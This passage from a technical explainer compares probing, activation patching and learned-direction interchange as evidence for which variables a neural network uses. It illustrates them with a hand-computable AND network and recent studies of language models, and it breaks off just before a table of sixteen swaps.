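# Four levels of evidence about what a neural network uses: probing, fixed-axis interchange, learned directions and multi-variable distributed interchange

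## What it means to say that a network uses a variable

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network computes its output in layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers and passes the results to the next. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every number, but people can learn very little from the numbers alone. Researchers therefore describe the computation in terms of variables that a person can understand, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a request is toxic, and say that the network "uses" these variables.

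Whether a network uses a particular variable can matter a good deal in practice. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal estimate of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two possibilities may be impossible to tell apart from the model's behavior on familiar requests, but a model that relies on toxicity itself is much more likely to keep refusing the right requests when they are unfamiliar.

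### Activations, directions and the choice of basis

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or piece of a word). The list for one input at one layer and token position is called an activation. An activation with two numbers is a point on a plane, and one with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Each neuron supplies one coordinate.

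An activation can be described along axes other than the neurons' own. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a component along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where a direction is a vector of length one. This component is the single number 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), the component is −1. The pair (2, −1) along these two directions describes the same point as (2, 1) along the neurons' axes, and either pair determines the other. A set of perpendicular directions that can describe every activation in this way is a basis, and changing from one such basis to another rotates the axes, possibly with a reflection.

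Describing activations in a different basis makes no difference to the network. The choice of basis matters when a researcher changes one coordinate and holds the others fixed. For example, adding 1 to the first neuron moves the point (2, 1) to (3, 1). Adding 1 to the component along (0.6, 0.8) moves it to (2.6, 1.8) instead, and the rest of the network may respond quite differently.

Individual neurons may not be the most useful units for describing a network's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that research in the 1980s found that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights during learning, tends to produce overlapping encodings, in which each variable is spread across many neurons and each neuron carries part of many variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*,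 conclude that the right unit of analysis is an empirical question. A researcher can start from a fixed axis, chosen without regard to the variable under test, or look for a direction that suits the variable. Fixed axes include neurons, attention heads (units that move information between tokens in a language model) and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

### What "uses" can mean

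Suppose a researcher studying the language model's refusals suspects that the model computes, at some layer, whether a request is toxic. The hypothesised variable is then "the request is toxic". Saying that the model uses this variable may mean several things.

A researcher who says that a network uses a variable may only mean that the variable can be read from the activations. If a probe, a separate model trained for the purpose, can predict toxicity from a layer's activation, then toxicity is decodable, which establishes that the information is present. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that a state can carry information that matters for the system's goals, in a format that is easy to decode, and still have no effect on behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes one way in which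 a layer could predict refusals without causing them, which is that an earlier layer encodes another concept that influences both the activation under study and the refusal. A probe would then do well, even though changing what it reads might not change any refusals.

A researcher may instead claim that changing part of the activation changes the output. The researcher overwrites that part, lets the network finish, and gets a refusal where there was none before. For Joshi and colleagues, this supports the claim that intervening here changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not yet the claim that this is the refusal mechanism. The overwritten part might carry the mention of a demographic group as well as the toxicity, or the new values might be so unlike anything the network normally computes that it refuses everything.

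Most people who say "uses" probably mean, more strongly, that the part plays the same role in the network as toxicity plays in some explicit account of how refusals come about. A very simple account would be "determine whether the request is toxic, and refuse if it is". This account predicts what should happen when a researcher copies the part's activation from one run into another. Copying it from a toxic request into a harmless one should make the model refuse, and the opposite swap should make it comply. A swap between two harmless requests, only one of which mentions the demographic group, should change nothing. This last swap tests whether the part represents toxicity or just mention of the group, which usually accompanies toxicity.

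Philosophers were drawing similar distinctions before interpretability researchers were. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, collects three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters because much of the point of explaining a network is to explain its mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation presupposes that something in the network represents part of speech and can misrepresent it. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of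 representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

### High-level models and interchange

To test a claim about a variable's role in a network, a researcher has to write that role down, usually as a high-level model. This is a small explicit algorithm whose variables the researcher proposes as a description of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a task with two pairs of objects, where the right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their high-level model has two intermediate variables, B1 for "the first pair match" and B2 for "the second pair match", and its output is true when B1 and B2 agree. Because the algorithm is explicit, anyone can set B2 to false by hand, whatever the objects are, and work out the resulting output.

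The corresponding operation on the network is an interchange, which many papers call activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the value of the chosen part of the activation. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, replaces the same part with the recorded value, and lets the run finish. The swap leaves the rest of that activation, and everything computed before it, as it was in the base run. The recorded value comes from a real run, so the network can produce it, but its combination with the rest of the base activation may be one that no input produces.

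To compare the two levels, the researcher also needs an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network and maps the values of that part to values of the variable. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand for the matching task, B1 corresponds to two hidden units and counts as true when they hold equal values. A later layer of four units corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. A high-level model may leave out detail as long as what remains gets the causes and effects right.

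Causal abstraction is the name for that proviso. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it by an equation that has to hold for every input *x* and every intervention that the alignment covers:

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

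Here 𝓛 is the network, 𝓗 is the high-level model, *I ← i* means setting part *I* of the network to the value *i*, and τ translates the network's values into the high-level model's. To compute the left-hand side, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it finish and translates the result. To compute the right-hand side, the researcher translates the input and the intervention, then runs the high-level model. If the two sides are always equal, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

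Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation without exception, so researchers count how often interchanges come out as predicted. The resulting figure is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For one variable and a set *X* of inputs it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Net}(b,s) = \mathrm{Alg}(b,s)\big]$$

where Net(*b*, *s*) is the network's output on base *b* after the swap from source *s*, translated into the high-level model's terms. Alg(*b*, *s*) is the high-level model's output after the same swap of the variable, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. An IIA of 1 means that every interchange gave the predicted output. If the researcher swaps two variables at once, each from a source of its own, the sum runs over triples of inputs and the divisor becomes |*X*|³.

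Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*, when base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures only whether the network and the algorithm agree on unaltered inputs. They also define IIA relative to a probability distribution over interchanges. Researchers can't run every pair on a large model, so the result depends on which pairs they draw. If the high-level model predicts no change in the output for most of these pairs, a high IIA is not very impressive.

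### Four tests, and where they came from

Four kinds of test can support a statement about use:

- Probing: the researcher trains a separate model to predict the variable from the activations.
- Fixed-axis interchange: the researcher swaps a given component, such as a neuron or an attention head, between two inputs and compares the output with the high-level model's prediction.
- Interchange along a learned direction: the researcher makes the same kind of swap, but along a direction that an optimisation procedure has found for the purpose.
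- Multi-variable distributed interchange: the researcher swaps several variables in one run, each along its own learned directions and each from its own source input.

Hypotheses further down this list allow more places where a variable might sit, and then more variables with separate roles. The list does not rank the levels by certainty. A search through all directions has many more chances to find one that gives the desired outputs than a test of a single neuron named in advance, and a carefully controlled probe can deserve more trust than a careless interchange. Baker and colleagues give a similar warning about their own ordering of concepts, from representations as information, to representations as usable, to representations as used. They write that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct" and that each suits different research projects. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability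 claims by Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks causal questions by the kind of evidence they require.

The tests were developed separately. According to Mueller and colleagues, probing spread in the second half of the 2010s, when language models had become too large to read neuron by neuron. Some of that work rested on a strong assumption, spelled out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. One influential argument of the period, based on probe accuracies at successive layers of BERT, was that the model handles surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. The first experiments that altered activations came in 2017 and 2018, and in one of them researchers used a trained probe to work out what edits to make. Interchange dates from about 2020, when separate groups applied it to language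 models. *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions by training, in 2023.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

The paper that introduced DAS opens its explanation with a network of two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its numbers are simple enough for pencil and paper. The inputs *x*1 and *x*2 are each 0 or 1, where 1 stands for "true". The hidden units are

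H1 = 0.940·*x*1 − 0.342·*x*2

H2 = 0.342·*x*1 + 0.940·*x*2

and the network outputs "true" if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is greater than zero. The two weights are the cosine and the sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer takes the point (*x*1, *x*2) and turns it by 20 degrees around the origin. Each hidden unit therefore mixes both inputs. There are only four inputs to consider:

| *x*1 | *x*2 | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1.8 | Output |
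|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.800 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.202 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.518 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.080 | true |

The output is true only when both inputs are true, so the network computes the logical function AND. The sum of the two hidden units, H1 + H2, equals 1.282·*x*1 + 0.598·*x*2. Neither term alone reaches the threshold of 1.8, but together they come to 1.880, which is only 0.080 above it. The first input has more than twice the weight of the second, although AND is symmetric in its inputs.

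The high-level model has two intermediate variables, V1 and V2, which hold the first and second inputs. Its output is V1 AND V2. The model matches the network on all four rows of the table, but so do other algorithms. One of them counts the true inputs, stores the count in a single variable C, and outputs "true" when C is 2.

The two algorithms give different outputs under an interchange. Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input (1, 0), both of which give "false". In the model with V1 and V2, swapping V1 brings in "true" from the source while V2 stays "true" from the base, so the output should become "true". In the counting model, swapping C replaces a count of 1 with a count of 1, so the output should stay "false". Which algorithm describes the network depends on whether some part of the hidden layer, either a single unit or a direction across both units, behaves as V1 does, and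 the table of inputs and outputs cannot show this.

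## Probing: reading a variable off the activations

A probe tests whether a variable can be decoded from a network's activations, which is the weakest meaning of the claim that the network "uses" the variable. The researcher records the activations without intervening on the network.

### How to train and score a probe

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model's tenth layer encodes whether a request is toxic might collect several thousand requests and label each one toxic or harmless. The researcher then runs the model on every request and saves the layer-ten activation at one token position, such as the last. Finally, the researcher trains the probe on most of the labelled activations and tests it on the rest.

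The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for every number in the activation **h**, plus a constant *b*, and turns them into a probability:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

This probability exceeds one half exactly when **w**·**h** + *b* is positive, so a linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space and a threshold along it. Gradient descent adjusts both to fit the training labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has one or more layers of hidden units between the activation and the prediction, so it can recognise patterns that no single threshold separates.

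A large probe can memorise its training data, so it has to be scored on held-out inputs. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained four probes of increasing size to predict a language model's final answer from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% for the smallest probe to 96% for the largest, which had 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on held-out questions stayed between 16% and 19%, about what guessing would give.

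The score also needs a baseline. If nine requests in ten are harmless, a probe that always outputs "harmless" is right 90% of the time.

High accuracy on held-out inputs, well above the baseline, shows that the activations carry information about the label in a form this class of probe can extract. But the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

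Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, synthetic puzzles whose answer is one of several named candidates. A probe recovered the final answer 86% of the time one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but only 18% of the time sixteen tokens earlier, which is chance. The probe might have been reading a settled decision or the next name the model was going to write. To separate the two, they took positions where the model was about to mention a candidate other than its final answer, and trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. The next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the final-answer probe 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. With a larger model on multiple-choice exam questions, the order was reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read. The model,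 task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so nobody yet knows what caused the reversal.

### Probing the AND network

The two-unit AND network from Geiger and colleagues shows how little a perfect score can mean. Its hidden layer takes these values:

| Input (*x*1, *x*2) | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | 0.598 |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | 0.342 | 1.282 |
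| (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 1.880 |

The first input variable, V1, can be decoded from a single neuron, H1. A probe that predicts "V1 is true" whenever H1 is above 0.3 is right on all four inputs.

Much else can be read off the activations too. The output layer computes the sum H1 + H2, which is a linear function of the activation. Thresholding this sum at 0.9 also reads V1 perfectly. Thresholding it at 0.3 reads "*x*1 OR *x*2" perfectly, since the sum exceeds 0.3 on every input except (0, 0). A nonlinear probe that predicts "true" when the sum lies between 0.3 and 1.6 reads "*x*1 XOR *x*2", which is true when exactly one input is true.

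No linear probe can read XOR here. The two points where XOR is true have the same midpoint, (0.299, 0.641), as the two points where it is false. A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so both pairs have the same average score. The probe therefore can't score both points of one pair above the threshold and both points of the other below it.

The network adds the two hidden units and compares the total with 1.8 to produce its output. It does not compute OR or XOR along the way. The thresholds at 0.3 and 1.6 exist only in the probes.

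There are sixteen ways to label four inputs as true or false. A linear probe can match fourteen of them, all except XOR and its opposite, and a small nonlinear probe can match all sixteen. A probe for almost any variable is therefore guaranteed a perfect score on this layer, because the layer only rotates its inputs and loses no information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state more generally that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A network with four possible inputs is an extreme case, since it leaves no inputs to hold out, but large networks have the same problem.

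The perfect score for V1 doesn't identify a unique direction either. The activation's component along the direction (0.940, 0.342) is exactly *x*1, but any direction within 45 degrees of that one also separates V1 without error. These directions include H1's axis, 20 degrees away, and the direction of the sum, 25 degrees away on the other side.

### Properties that the task does not need

Trained networks also carry information that their task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), compared models trained on data where the task required a grammatical property with models trained on data where it did not. The properties were verb tense, subject number and object number (singular or plural). Probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. The result held even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so pretrained word vectors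 alone do not explain it.

Training penalises a network for wrong outputs but usually does little to remove harmless information. A network may therefore encode tense even if tense doesn't help it produce the right outputs.

Researchers have proposed several repairs to probing. They fix different faults, and the first two leave this one alone.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn the task with little help from the representation. Their 2019 experiments used ELMo, a language model released in 2018, and probes that assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word.

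They paired this task with a control task. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random, and every occurrence of the word kept that tag in any context. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they have nothing to do with language. A probe can score well on them only by recognising which word it has been given and memorising the tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

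| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real tags, but it also learned random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy shows much less about ELMo. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain such probes, did not help (selectivity fell to 4.1), but shrinking the hidden layer did. The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often tagged "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it had itself combined "ends in -s" with "is a name".

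Selectivity can change which layer appears to represent a property best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and that the probe relied on it. The probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network run on ELMo's word vectors, almost the same as on the second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6.

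On the AND network, the equivalent control is to label the four inputs at random. The best linear probe then has 100% accuracy on fourteen of the sixteen possible labellings and 75% on the other two, for an average of 96.9%. The perfect score for V1 therefore has a selectivity of only about 3 points, which makes it almost meaningless.

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), agreed that probes need controls but objected to this control task. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore memorises each word's tag, so the comparison is between two different kinds of problem.

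More recent controls target the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they must be using information besides position.

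### Description length

Comparing accuracies also doesn't show how much effort each probe needed, which can differ greatly between two probes with the same accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort as well.

They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 1 bit when the probability is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when it is 0.9, and about 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. The receiver needs the probe too, so the total also includes the bits needed to send it.

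Voita and Titov count the cost of the probe in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges more for weights that need high precision. The online code avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a model, both sides train the same probe on that block, the sender uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With *K* possible labels and blocks that end at items *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₛ, the total is

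$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ items. A property that a probe learns from few examples gives a short code.

The experiment reused the ELMo data and the control task, with an MLP probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was only modestly higher for real tags (97.5%) than for random ones (91.9%), but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Without any model, the 950,028 tags would take more than 5 million bits, so the real tags compress about sixtyfold and the random ones about elevenfold. On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code, 163 kilobits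 against 267. The online code gave similar results.

The two repairs can rank layers differently. The code for real tags is shorter on ELMo's first layer than on its second (85 kilobits against 103), while Hewitt and Liang found the second more selective. Code length is shorter when the property is easy to learn from a layer by any route, but selectivity is lower when word identity is easy to learn from that layer.

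Neither of them tests whether the network uses the variable. On the AND network, description length would count against XOR, which needs two thresholds, but not against OR, which needs only one, as V1 does.

### Removing what the probe reads

A researcher can also test behaviour, by removing the information and checking whether the network still does its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations, passed the result to the word-prediction layer, and measured how the predictions changed. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether BERT relied on a property. They also used the method to re-examine the argument, based on probe accuracies, about the order in which BERT's layers process language.

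For a linear probe whose direction is the unit vector **w**, a single removal is

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

Removing the probe's direction **w** from an activation sets the component along **w** to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. One removal is often not enough, because a second probe trained on what remains may find the same property along another direction. The researcher can then remove that direction too, and repeat.

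The AND network shows how this test can mislead. The difference H2 − H1 is 0, 1.282, −0.598 and 0.684 on the four inputs, so a threshold at 0.3 reads *x*2 perfectly. Removing that direction sets both hidden units to half of H1 + H2, which preserves their sum and leaves the output unchanged on all four inputs. The network still uses *x*2, because its output differs between (1, 0) and (1, 1), where only *x*2 changes. The removal therefore shows that the network does not rely on the H2 − H1 direction, but not that it ignores *x*2, which reaches the output through another direction.

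Now suppose the researcher removes the direction of H1 + H2 because a probe reads OR from it. The sum becomes zero for every input and the network always outputs "false", so its answer on (1, 1) changes. This change doesn't show that the network uses OR, because the same component also carries V1 and the final answer.

Repeating the removal doesn't help much in so small a network. With H2 − H1 removed, a new linear probe can still get *x*2 right on three inputs out of four, which is better than chance. A second removal would therefore have to take out the remaining direction, leaving the layer empty. A layer with a thousand dimensions can lose many directions, but each extra one may take unrelated information with it.

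### A reasoning model whose probe directions did almost nothing

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, carried out a removal test on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recent kind of network. The model has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles without writing out any reasoning. It refines two internal states over as many as sixteen rounds, updating the low-level state more often than the high-level one.

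On Sudoku, linear probes on the final high-level state predicted whether a digit clashed with another in its row, column or box with accuracies of 88.3%, 87.8% and 87.5%. Removing the probe directions with the formula above did almost no damage, about the same as removing an equal number of random directions. Setting the whole high-level state to zero in every round lowered the share of correctly filled cells by 19.3 percentage points, from 81.8%.

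The state clearly matters, though apparently not along the probe directions. As with H2 − H1, this result concerns only the directions tested, and the study contains some evidence that they are partly accidental. The researchers trained each probe several times from different random starts and measured the cosine between the resulting directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the Sudoku clashes it averaged about 0.71. For a probe that detects dead ends in mazes it was 0.02, even though the probe was right 83.5% of the time, so each run had found a different direction that worked. (*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes some inert probe directions to training without a penalty on large weights.) The model may well use row clashes along directions that these probes missed.

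Some of the probes also do little or no better than a constant guess. A probe for whether each cell holds the right digit scored 82.5%, but the model fills about 82% of cells correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do nearly as well. For mazes, a probe on the low-level state predicted with 92.1% accuracy whether the model had drawn a valid path, but about 93% of the paths were valid, so always predicting "valid" would do at least as well.

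The probes also did not help the researchers decide which of the two states to investigate. On mazes, both states gave high probe scores for valid paths. When the researchers replaced the low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round.

### Perfect probes and failed swaps

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, May 2026) found a starker contrast in a language model. Cheng and Zhang gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five worked examples of a task, followed by a new item to complete. They used eight tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, repeating it, or naming its opposite. A very simple probe averaged the activations for each task and assigned a new activation to the task with the nearest average. At the last token of the worked examples, it identified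 the task 100% of the time.

Cheng and Zhang then tried to switch the model to another task by replacing the activation at that token with the average activation from prompts for the other task. This interchange never made the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Even setting the activation to zero at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%.

Swapping activations at many positions at once did work, at least for some tasks. The researchers gave the model examples of repeating a word and, at layer 8, replaced the activations at all the example tokens with those from the capitals task. The model then put the new word in capitals in 96% of 50 trials. Swapping activations only at the examples' outputs gave 94%, and swapping them only at the inputs gave 0%.

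The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. The average over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7%, and 40 of the pairs were below 10%. The controls also gave mixed results. Activations from random sources never caused a switch. But in a smaller run on the favourable pair, the right activations in shuffled positions still caused one 55% of the time, compared with 95% in the correct order.

Cheng and Zhang say that probe accuracy "completely fails to predict causal importance", meaning that even a perfect probe at a position does not predict whether changing that position will matter. That seems right for single positions, but the probe's measurement was still accurate. Each of the five examples carries information about the task, so when one changes, the other four still indicate the original task. A network with several copies of the information would be expected to show no effect from a single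 swap, so that result does not show that the network ignores the copy at that position. It is also unclear whether the probe was detecting the task itself, because many of these tasks can be told apart by what their outputs look like. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations encode the format of the output more than the abstract task.

### Low scores, and the case for probing

A low score may mean that the information is missing, or that it is there in a form the probe can't extract. No linear probe can extract XOR from the AND network, for example. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to predict which word in a sentence depends on which. A simple probe was right 89.0% of the time, and an MLP 92.3%. Even after allowing for the MLP's greater power to memorise, they took the gap to mean that the simple probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

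Training a probe can also fail outright. In one of Han and colleagues' follow-up experiments, only 2 of 12 probes for the next name improved on their own training data. They had read the next name almost perfectly on the same family of puzzles, using a different probe and different positions, so they count such failures as missing results and do not conclude that the information is absent.

To check how faint a signal their main probe could detect, they also added an artificial signal for the correct answer to each activation and retrained the probe. It recovered the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth. On the unmodified activations, it had scored 22.1%. If the model represents its final answer at those positions along the direction they tested, the signal is probably weaker than a thirtieth of the full-strength artificial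 one. The probe could still have missed an answer encoded along some other direction.

A probe failure backed by this sort of check is useful because a researcher can then look elsewhere first. Probing also takes little compute. One run per input yields activations for every layer and position, and a researcher can train any number of probes on them afterwards. An interchange needs a fresh run for each pair of inputs and each part of the network, so it makes sense to scan widely with probes and save interventions for the promising places. A decodable variable may be enough for someone who only wants to detect toxic requests and doesn't need to explain refusals.

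How well a probe identifies promising places to intervene depends on how much of the activation it reads. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activation of the model Chameleon-7B scored 100% at all 32 layers, so its scores did not help choose where to intervene. A probe restricted to a single axis was more informative. It reached 100% at layer 5, where changing the activation along that axis also had the largest effect. But it did well across roughly the first half of the network, so its accuracy alone could not have identified layer 5.

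*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those the model's output was most sensitive to. Deleting these shared features changed the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe's features were still a much better starting point than random ones, and intervening on them could identify those that affect the answer.

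Probes and interventions sometimes agree. Of the layers Han and colleagues tried on their puzzles, layer 20 was the first where a probe could read the next name. In an exploratory interchange at that layer, they replaced the activation just before one name with the activation from just before another. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position, and its final answer hardly ever changed. This is what one would expect from the probes. Han and colleagues interpret the result cautiously because the full activation just before a name must contain whatever the later layers use to write that name, so swapping all of it was likely to work whichever part the probe had found.

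## Swapping neurons and other fixed components

Swapping a whole activation, as Han and colleagues did, cannot show which part of it matters. A researcher can learn more by swapping a smaller part. The easiest parts to try are those defined without reference to a particular variable, such as single neurons.

### The procedure

An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network first adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in the hidden unit L3, and then adds the third. The test has five steps:

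1. Choose the component, here L3, and the variable it should stand for, here the sum of the first two numbers.
2. Run the network on the base input, (1, 3, 5). The output is 9.
3. Run it on the source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the value of L3. The output is 15.
4. Run the base input again, replace L3's value with the recorded one, and let the network finish.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the two outputs. The sum of the first two numbers becomes 9 while the third number is still 5, so the output should be 14.

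Only an output of 14 supports the hypothesis. An output of 9 would mean that L3 made no difference on this pair, and an output of 15 would suggest that the swap had also carried over the third number. One match is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats the test on many pairs and reports the IIA.

### Choosing what to swap

The largest part a researcher can swap at one layer and token position is the whole activation. In the two-unit AND network, copying both hidden units from the source always produces the source's output, whatever variables the units encode, because the output layer has no other input. In a language model, later layers also take input from other token positions, so a successful swap does show that this site carries information that affects the output, but not which variable it carries.

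A neuron is the smallest component that researchers usually swap, since its activation is a single number. For an attention head, they can swap either its output vector or its attention weights, which set how much the head reads from each token.

The first principal component is the direction along which the recorded activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all earlier ones. The network doesn't necessarily use a direction just because activations vary widely along it. In the AND network, if all four inputs are equally common, the variance is 0.25 along every direction, so any two perpendicular axes could serve as the principal components. But if *x*2 were true only one time in ten, independently of *x*1, the first principal component would be (0.940, 0.342), the direction along which the component equals *x*1. Whether a principal component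 matches a variable can therefore depend on which inputs the researcher collected.

In a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, each feature has a fixed direction **d**. For any given activation, the autoencoder assigns every feature a strength *f*, which is zero for most of them, and the strengths times the directions add up to roughly the original activation. To swap one feature, the researcher changes its strength from the base value to the source value:

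$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + (f_{\text{source}} - f_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Swapping a principal component or an autoencoder feature usually changes many neurons at once. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) describes autoencoder features as distributed across overlapping sets of neurons. Principal components and autoencoder features still count as fixed axes here because the methods that find them use neither labels for the variable being tested nor the results of any swap.

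### Interchange and ablation

Ablation also overwrites a component, but with zero or an average value, to test whether the network needs the component. Interchange uses the component's value from another real input, so the result can also depend on what that value represents.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that adds four numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the sum of the last two, and the output adds the units together. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each unit holds 7 and the output is 14. The paper uses this example to show that a method which scores each unit's contribution to the output gives both units the same score. Ablation doesn't distinguish the units on this input either, because setting either one to zero leaves an output of 7.

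With (1, 1, 5, 2) as the source input, swapping the first unit brings in 2 and changes the output to 9, while swapping the second brings in another 7 and leaves the output at 14. The different results show that the units respond to different inputs.

In the AND network, setting either H1 or H2 to zero makes the output "false" on every input, and so does replacing either with its average. The network needs both units, but these results don't indicate which of them, if either, stands for the first input.

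### All sixteen swaps in the AND network

The hypothesis is that H1 stands for V1, the variable that holds the first input. Since there are four possible bases and four possible sources, a researcher can test it completely. After each swap, the network adds the source's H1 to the base's H2 and outputs "true" if the total is above 1.8. The totals are:

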